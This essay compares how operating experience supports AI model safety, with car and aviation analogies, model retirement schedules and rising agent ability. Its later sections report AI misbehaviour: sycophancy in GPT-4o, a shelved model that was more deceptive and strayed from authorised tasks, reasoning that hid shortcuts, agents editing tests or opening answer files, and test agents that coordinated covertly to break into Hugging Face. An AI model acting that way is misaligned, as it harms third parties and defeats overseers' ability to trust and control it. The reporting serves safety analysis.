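"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. That is how far they would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's fleet averaged about 3.6 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would cover the distance in about a year and a half.

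Waymo has driven about 275 million miles, but that doesn't settle the question. Its figures imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and it doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. One fatal crash would raise the mileage required to about 435 million, and three would raise it to about 710 million.

The required mileage also depends on which human drivers Waymo has to match. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-freeway roads. To match that rate, Waymo would need to drive only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

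The calculation assumes that the cars don't change. If Waymo replaced its software every two months, each release would drive about 31 million miles, far less than 275 million. Adding the miles from all the releases together is reasonable if each release is at least as safe as the ones before it. Otherwise, the total mostly shows how well Waymo decides which software to release. That is still useful, because the same people and tests will judge the next release. The steady reduction in the table suggests that they have judged well so far, but the total can't rule out one bad release among many good ones.

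Waymo defends pooling its miles by arguing that dividing them would leave too few crashes in each part for reliable statistics. That argument was strong in 2023 but is weaker now, because Waymo's cars have about eight injury crashes every four weeks at the recent rate. If a new release reached the whole fleet at once and doubled that rate for four weeks, a simple statistical test would detect the change about three times out of four. The test would probably miss a 50% rise. Waymo could therefore look for large humps after each release, and other researchers could do the same if Waymo published the release dates.

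Driverless car companies can also compare releases without waiting for crashes, by testing each new release in simulations of past crashes. In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

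### The freeway pause and recalls

Waymo's driverless cars had a long record on city streets but still failed in new ways on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a remedy, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

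The freeway incidents would not have changed Waymo's headline figure, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and a car that enters a closed road without hitting anything isn't in a crash. The statistics and the decision to stop freeway rides can both be right, since they concern different roads and different failures. Experience on city streets may have carried over to much of freeway driving but not to the rare case of police closing the road.

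### GPT-4o's flattery

No developer of language models publishes a rate comparable to injury crashes per million miles. Outsiders can see some incidents and dates, but they can't tell how many requests went wrong or compare the rate with an earlier model's. Individual incidents can still show how a developer finds a fault and whether its later models have it too.

The best documented is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

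1. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.
2. By Sunday, users' reactions and its own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong. The model was not only praising people too much but also endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.
3. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
4. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

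OpenAI thought the flattery came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and adding these ratings weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery in its release process, and it went ahead because its automated tests had gone well and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when other results looked good, and announce small updates as well as large ones. A larger user trial would probably not have replaced such tests, because people who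 enjoy being flattered tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up.

OpenAI seems to have applied the lesson to later models. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported in *Introducing GPT-5* that flattering replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. A week later, it made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too cold. OpenAI said its tests, which were prompted by the failure of a model it had since replaced, had found no increase in flattery.

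The 14.5% also shows that GPT-4o still flattered people after OpenAI withdrew the update in April. The withdrawal removed only the sudden increase in flattery, which took OpenAI five days, and the larger improvement came with the model's replacement. That improvement reduced $S$, the faults that the old model never lost, in the earlier formula for a new model's starting failure rate. But OpenAI measured these results itself, on its own prompts, so they can't show how often GPT-5 flattered people in ordinary use.

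### Lessons from GPT-6.1 and a training mistake

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the news.

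This is the clearest case of a developer catching a worse successor before the public could use it. It supports the view that tests can carry experience from one model to the next. But passing a test means less if the developer keeps trying new candidates until one succeeds. If a test catches 90% of flawed models and a developer submits five flawed candidates, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass. OpenAI had only one publicly known failure before GPT-6.2, so this is more a reason for caution about the method than about that model.

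Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, when it was becoming harder to see.

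The remedy is a rule about training, so it can apply to every later model. Google cited the incident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But knowing the rule was not enough to prevent the mistake, which happened after researchers at OpenAI had published evidence of the same effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). A developer also needs an automatic check that the penalty applies only where it should.

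### Time to correct a fault

Developers can correct some faults well within the two months that an Opus model is typically the newest in its line. The table compares three OpenAI faults with that interval.

| Fault | Days from release to correction | Share of 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 5 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4's handling of images | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2's reasoning time, set too low | 25 | 42% |

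These three faults are ones that OpenAI found, corrected and announced, so they were probably quicker to fix than most. Each also had a simple remedy, such as restoring an earlier version or setting. GPT-4o's milder flattery lasted longer. The model came out in May 2024, and GPT-5 substantially reduced the problem about 15 months later.

Whether a slow correction helps users depends on whether the next model has the same fault. Suppose developers need 90 days to find and correct a fault, and each model is the main product for 60 days. If the successor inherits the fault, the investigation continues and the correction arrives 30 days into the successor's service. If each successor instead has a different fault that also takes 90 days to correct, the investigation starts again each time, and users always have a model with an uncorrected fault, even though the developers eventually understand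 every fault.

Replacing a model therefore does the least harm when its faults are obvious within days or persist from model to model, and the most when they are new in each model and slow to find. Public records can't show how common these new, slow-to-find faults are, because a developer has little reason to finish investigating a fault in a model it has already replaced.

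## Version pinning and model retirement schedules

A replaced AI model usually stays in service for months, so customers don't have to switch at every release. Developers specify a model in each request their software sends, and they can choose one fixed version instead of whichever is newest. This practice, called version pinning, lets people keep using what they have learned about a model until its retirement, when the provider stops serving it.

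### Dated names, aliases and rerouting

The name "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to one fixed set of weights, while "gemini-flash-latest" is an alias that Google can point to a different model at any time. Google switched it to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Software that used the alias changed models both times, even if nobody had edited it.

A name without a date may still refer to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives "claude-opus-4-5" as another name for one dated model, and Anthropic's newer models have no dates in their names. This can confuse developers. One asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated version shut down. OpenAI plans to shut down both on 11 December 2026.

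Customers who request a model by its exact name can still get a different one after that model is retired. When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail, so customers find out immediately. Google sometimes reroutes the requests to another model instead. From 1 December 2026 it sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, and requests for 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements. Rerouting can keep a customer's software running, but the customer may not notice the change. Some software will break anyway, because the newer models no longer accept certain settings.

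### What can change around a pinned model

Pinning a version fixes the model's weights, but not the filters, tools and serving software around them. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who had selected GPT-4o were therefore sometimes talking to a different model.

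Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so they avoid some of the changes that affect app users, but changes to the API can still affect them. In October 2026 Anthropic released an API version in which no model accepts "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A developer who relies on that setting has to pin the API version as well as the model.

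Customers who fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, can also lose the corrections they made. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they came from, and from 6 January 2027 it will no longer let customers start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to stop a recurring mistake will lose that correction on 14 January and won't be able to train it into a successor on that platform. The customer can still use the training examples to write instructions or tests, or to fine-tune another company's model, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google Cloud opened to fine-tuning in November 2026.

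### Notice before retirement

Providers call the announcement of a retirement a deprecation. The table compares their promises with recent cases. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, sets its own dates. The Azure dates for GPT-4.1 come from *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker. The rule for Google's previews comes from a forum reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*.

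| Provider | Stated minimum | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months' notice, 3 for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days' notice | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google, Gemini API | 2 weeks' notice for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days. Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days |
| Microsoft, Azure | 12 months' availability, plus 6 for existing customers | GPT-4.1: 18 months' availability |

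OpenAI allows itself to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason for the short notice on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for several retirements it announced in the first half of 2025, and has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025.

Google changed its plans quickly. On 18 September 2026, it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, but said they were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Forty-five days later, it deprecated two of the three main models. It announced the rerouting of Gemini 3.7 Flash in its changelog on the day the change took effect, 56 days after the model's release. Google Cloud customers had longer, since the platform still listed 3.7 Flash as supported in mid-November.

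The notice period limits how thoroughly a customer can test the replacement. OpenAI advises running representative requests through both models before switching. Suppose a customer also runs all of its 1,000 daily requests through the new model and checks every answer. If the new model makes no serious mistakes in 60 days, the $3/n$ rule gives a 95% upper bound of one in 20,000 on its failure rate. With 14 days' notice, the bound rises to about one in 4,700.

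### Service lives of models released in 2025

The next table covers the general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025. It leaves out previews, "pro" modes, models with downloadable weights, and variants for chat, coding, research, sound or images. Release dates for Google's models come from Google Cloud, and those for the other models come from endoflife.date, a community-run tracker of product support. The end dates come from the companies' schedules, Releasebot and endoflife.date. For Gemini 2.5, the end date is the day Google began rerouting requests on the Gemini API.

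| Model | Released | Retired or due to retire | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 360 |
| Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 Oct 2025 | No date | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 | 424 |
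| o3-mini | 31 Jan 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 630 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 640 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 Apr 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 557 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 604 |
| o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 555 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | 505 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | No date | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 481 |
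| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 461 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22 Jul 2025 | No date | – |

The median service life of the 20 models with end dates is 491 days, or about 16 months. If the providers of the other three models keep to their notice periods, the median for all 23 will be between 491 and 505 days.

The A320 has been in service for 38 years, nearly thirty times as long as a model that is in service for 16 months. But 16 months is much longer than the two to four months between releases. Claude Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus model for 73 days of its 424-day lifetime.

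Service lives may be getting shorter. According to endoflife.date, OpenAI served GPT-4 for 1,319 days, although that name covered several dated versions, each of which may have had a shorter life. Google is ending Gemini 4 Argon's service after 63 days. But Argon is one of the few 2026 models with an end date, and the first of any year's models to be retired are bound to have had short service lives.

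Sixteen months limits how much evidence anyone can collect about one version. A hundred copies running constantly for 491 days would accumulate about 1.2 million hours of operation. Without a failure, that would be enough for level 1 of the safety standard IEC 61508, but not for level 2. Pinning the weights alone also wouldn't meet the standard's requirement for an identical system.

Pinning reduces the time users spend adjusting to new models. If they need three weeks to get used to each one, someone who adopts every Opus release, at one every 60 days, spends 35% of the time adjusting. Someone who keeps each version for 424 days and then moves to the newest spends 5%. The second user skips about six of every seven releases, but is about three releases behind on average, and each switch is probably a bigger change.

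### Extended access and preserved weights

OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and Microsoft lets existing Azure customers use a model six months longer than new customers can. Google Cloud postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from October 2026 to March 2027.

Google also told customers that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026, according to *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a forum post by a customer with a family wellness app. The app had to process its data in Canada, and the recommended replacements did not yet run there. Google had given two different dates for the change, 16 and 20 October, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did not become available in Canada until 9 November.

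These arrangements extend access without promising corrections, whereas Mozilla's slower-changing version of Firefox offered both. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be fixed weights with filters that the provider keeps updating.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to migrate and stops researchers from comparing old models with new ones. Storing weights adds no operating experience, but it would let Anthropic check whether a fault it finds in 2028 was already present in a 2026 model.

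### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many with the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default.

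Developers could keep using GPT-4o through the API, but not the version that ChatGPT users knew best. OpenAI had offered that version to developers only under the moving alias "chatgpt-4o-latest". VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that developers had about three months to migrate. OpenAI removed the alias four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. It had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the alias's improvements to a dated version, but as of Wu's study in August 2026, the newest dated version was still the one from November 2024.

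*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and categorised every post. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both. Some people had spent a long time learning the model's quirks, working out how to word requests and building routines around its answers. One person who used it in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow.

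Lai also concluded that taking away people's choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about rights. The evidence is that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. Both measures come from matching words in the same posts, so they can't establish that the loss of choice caused the rights language, and Lai treats the link as an association.

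Wu studied the protest over a longer period, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship with the model, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together, the category closest to lost working habits. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini in January 2027, and other researchers then won't be able to repeat the sorting with the same model through OpenAI's standard API.

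Neither study can show how common these losses were among ChatGPT's users. People who liked GPT-5 or didn't care had little reason to post under a protest hashtag. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, with an average of about four posts each, and those in Wu's came from 6,270, with about ten each, so the percentages describe posts rather than people. People may also exaggerate in public. The studies establish that some users lost working habits they valued, but not whether those users then made more mistakes with GPT-5.

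### Planned changes to medical AI

A company that has to prove its product safe can't treat a new model as a routine update. Aviation regulators tie approval to a certified design, and the US Food and Drug Administration does much the same for medical devices. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device usually has to apply again. That discourages manufacturers from retraining AI software on new data, which could often make it more accurate.

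In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, including how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve.
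3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, the manufacturer of a program that detects strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it for another brand of scanner. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without submitting a new application. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails the tests, or a change that makes the program detect tumours as well.

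The plan is a compromise between the strict reading of IEC 61508, under which a program's past record no longer counts after even a small change, and the AI industry's practice of releasing a new model whenever the developer judges it ready. The manufacturer must set the pass mark before seeing the new version's results, which makes disappointing results harder to excuse.

This approach suits narrow changes to a device with one purpose. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything a new training run might change. A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's model also doesn't control when that company retires the model. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. If a switch to a new model needed such an application,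 60 days' notice could be too short even if the manufacturer applied on the first day.

### The cost of keeping old versions

A pinned model keeps its faults as well as its familiar behaviour. Anthropic uses the term "legacy" for models that no longer receive updates. Developers who stay with GPT-4o until January 2027 will have gone without GPT-5's reduction in flattery for 17 months. But those who had pinned the November 2024 version never received the April 2025 update that made the flattery much worse. Pinning blocks both good and bad updates, so it helps most when a new model has had little use and its faults are still unknown.

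Old versions also take up the provider's attention. The number of versions of one line in service at the same time is roughly

$$\frac{\text{service life}}{\text{release interval}} = \frac{424}{60} \approx 7$$

for the Opus line. In early December 2026 Anthropic was serving six Opus models and 18 models in all. If somebody finds a new way around a model's safeguards, Anthropic may have to test and protect every one of them. If it kept each Opus model for ten years at the same pace of release, it would be serving about sixty. Customers would also be spread across more versions, and rare faults in each would take longer to appear. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives similar reasons for retiring little-used versions in 2025: to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

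Downloadable weights avoid forced retirement. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can keep the same weights, filters and serving software for decades, building up a long record for one unchanged system. But the hospital also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. The developer can't withdraw copies on other people's computers or add a filter to them, and it may not know who has them. If it publishes a corrected version, each owner has to hear about it, test it and install it. A large hospital may have staff for this, but a small clinic could keep running a faulty model for years after the developer corrected it.

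## Whether new AI models do the same job as the old ones

Even a long record for one unchanged model covers only the work people gave it. An airline that buys a new aircraft type usually flies it between the same airports and under the same rules as the old one, but people soon give a new AI model tasks that its predecessor couldn't do. The operational profile then changes along with the model, so past experience may not apply even if the new model is better at everything.

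The overall failure rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model:

$$\lambda = \sum_j w_j f_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the share of use that goes to one kind of task and $f_j$ is the failure rate on it. Suppose an old model fails at 1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and 10% of its tasks are long. Its overall failure rate is 2.9%. The new model halves both rates, and its users are so pleased that they make half of their tasks long ones. The overall rate rises to 5.25%. These users may still be better off, because they used to do most of the long tasks themselves, but they see nearly twice as many failures per task from a model that is twice as reliable.

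A clean record helps least with tasks that used to be rare. If an old model has handled a million requests without a serious failure, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about one in 333,000 on its rate of serious failure. But if only 100 of those requests were jobs lasting several days, the bound for such jobs is about 3%. If these jobs grow to 5% of all requests, they alone could cause a serious failure in about one of every 670 requests, even if the new model is as reliable as the old one at every kind of task.

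### Growth in ability during 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts an AI agent into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games. Leading AI systems scored 0.26% when the foundation launched the test on 25 March 2026 (ARC Prize, 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI replaced its flagship model four times between the launch and that result.

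That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. OpenAI had already found that two settings improved GPT-5.6's score, one that kept the model's reasoning from earlier steps and one that condensed long histories. Customers may therefore change what a model can do by changing only the software around it.

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents complete research tasks for its own staff without help, which is closer to office work than playing games with hidden rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were therefore more reliable on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in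 March. Because the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, the figures understate the improvement if they kept choosing harder ones, or overstate it if they learned what agents do well.

Ability also varies by kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, so success at one kind of work is weak evidence of success at the other.

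Growth of this kind began well before 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, task length would grow by about 22% over the 60 days between typical Opus releases, and nearly fivefold over the 16 months that a model typically stays in service. Customers who switch only when a model retires therefore get a much larger change in what they can ask for.

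### Longer tasks for newer models

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the best evidence that people actually use the new abilities that models gain. OpenAI's researchers have increasingly given agents longer and higher-level tasks. In January they used agents mostly to write code. By August their use of agents had grown in every category of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments, though high-level planning was still a tiny share.

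The amount of work grew too. Until June, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than the research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. To review all of this work, a researcher would have to go through it about three times as fast as the agents did it, and do nothing else.

Total failures may well have risen as a result, even though the failure rate fell. On the two-to-four-hour tasks, unaided agents failed 77 times out of 100 in March and 54 times out of 100 in October. Total failures on these tasks would rise if researchers gave agents at least 43% more of them.

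Many of these failures probably did little harm, because people were still involved. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a person to intervene at least once. Its figures measure the length and type of work rather than the risk, and a one-minute command can do more damage than a day of coding. OpenAI's researchers also get new models early and know them unusually well, so other people may change their habits more slowly.

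### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness that it must use to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the records of about 1,300 agents. Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

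Many of the agents were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to also check their method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

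The incident is a poor guide to how often released models do such things. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters switched off. OpenAI later found that running the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

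### Warning signs before the attack

Experience with earlier chat models could hardly have revealed this kind of failure. A chat model that answers one question at a time can't work for days or come across other agents, and early ones lacked the skill to find unknown security flaws. A billion conversations with such a model would contain no opportunity for an attack like this one, so the $3/n$ rule could not bound its probability, even if none of them had gone wrong.

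Developers had known for about a decade that AI systems sometimes find unintended ways to score well. OpenAI, for example, recalls an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written by one of the three investigators, describes the typical case known to the public six months earlier, in which a single agent would edit the tests it had to pass or open a file of answers it wasn't supposed to see. Cotra began the investigation expecting something similar, with a few agents that had broken out separately to steal answers. Since a specialist misjudged the attack even after it had happened, a developer with only chat records had little chance of predicting it.

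OpenAI had recent experience with agents, which was much more useful. Its technical report describes a training run on 12 May in which an agent needed a data file that it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents exchanging messages during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

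The system that carried the messages crashed in early July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't realise how important the messages were. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. As before the Mont Sainte-Odile crash, some people had information that those who most needed it hadn't received.

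Fifty-seven days passed between the first note and the new message board, slightly less than the average time between Opus releases. A developer can therefore gain useful experience from training new models as well as from the public use of old ones, but it has to act on that experience quickly. The repair also shows the limits of a correction made outside the weights. OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used, but it had trained the research model while those routes were open, and agents running on that model found another one.

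The $3/n$ rule also requires that one demand not affect the next, and agents that communicate violate this condition. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a way to attack. If they work alone, the expected number of attackers is one. If any agent that discovers a way tells the others and 90% of them join, there is a 63% chance of about 900 attackers, and the expected number is about 570. A developer who had tested the agents only in isolation could have measured the chance of discovery correctly and still greatly underestimated the danger.

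OpenAI wasn't alone in having such trouble. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes agents that took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests, and calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. In December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

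### Long flights on two engines

Aircraft have also taken on new jobs, as when jets replaced slower piston airliners. When twin-engine aircraft later began making long flights over water, regulators handled that change much more gradually.

From 1953 a US rule generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. This ruled out the most direct routes across much of the ocean. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, for aircraft and airlines that met extra conditions. One condition was that the engines seldom shut down in flight, with a guideline of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit.

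To see why the guideline became stricter, let $r$ be the shutdown rate per engine hour, $T$ the length of the flight and $D$ the time needed to reach an airport on one engine. If engines fail independently, the chance of losing one engine and then the other on the way to the airport is roughly

$$P \approx 2rT \times rD.$$

For an eight-hour flight, this gives about one in 12 million at the 120-minute limit and one in 52 million at the 180-minute limit. By this measure, flights could go 50% farther from an airport and still be about four times as safe. The assumption that engines fail independently is weak here too, because one maintenance mistake can stop both. Airlines therefore try not to let the same mechanic do the same work on both engines.

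The FAA allowed the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service in 1995, while some other types had needed years of service to get this permission. Boeing had put the 777 through a long test programme and could draw on experience with earlier twin-engine aircraft. So experience with older types can carry over to a new one, even for a demanding job, if people know which failures matter and can test for them.

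AI developers could extend permission in the same way, letting agents work longer without supervision as the rate of harmful actions falls. A developer would need 30,000 jobs without harm to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 does harm. A popular service might complete that many in a day. If a person needs ten minutes to check each job, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for 50 people. That would fit between two releases, although ten minutes may be far too short for a job that lasted days.

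Deciding what to count is harder for AI agents than for aircraft engines. Aviation regulators had always known that engines could stop, so they could set a limit on shutdowns before they allowed longer flights. OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving notes for one another before anyone had decided how serious that was. The FAA also took three years to extend the permitted diversion time from 120 to 180 minutes, while OpenAI's agents took seven months to move to tasks twice as long, with a higher success rate.

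### Work that stays the same

Much AI use doesn't change when the model does. When Google rerouted requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the new model received the same kinds of request that customers' software had been sending to the old one. A program that uses a model to sort invoices will keep sending it invoices until somebody rewrites the program. For such work, the old model's failures and test suites are still relevant, and the main danger is that the new model fails at tasks the old one handled correctly. Even at OpenAI, where researchers added new uses for agents, the use of agents to write code kept growing.

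Greater ability can also remove old errors, as the falling failure rate on research tasks suggests. It might reduce cheating too, because an agent that can solve a task has less to gain from a shortcut. But OpenAI found that the shortcuts became more complex as its models improved. Greater ability also doesn't help when a task is impossible, as in May, when the agent couldn't reach the file it needed. And if people give better models harder tasks, agents may get stuck as often as before.

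OpenAI's remedy is to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. Later models could receive the same training even if their tasks are quite different, because knowing when to stop is useful in most jobs.

### New types and new kinds of transport

How much an old model's record is worth therefore depends on the use:

| Use | Closest case in aviation | Value of the old model's record |
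|---|---|---|
| Software that sends the same kinds of request | A new type on an existing route | High, apart from the new model's own errors |
| Everyday questions in a chat app | A new type whose routes slowly change | High at first, lower as people ask for more |
| Coding tasks of several hours with human help | Twin-engine flights farther from an airport | Good for shorter tasks, but longer ones need their own record |
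| Many agents working for days with access to other systems | A new kind of transport | Low, unless it includes similar work by agents |

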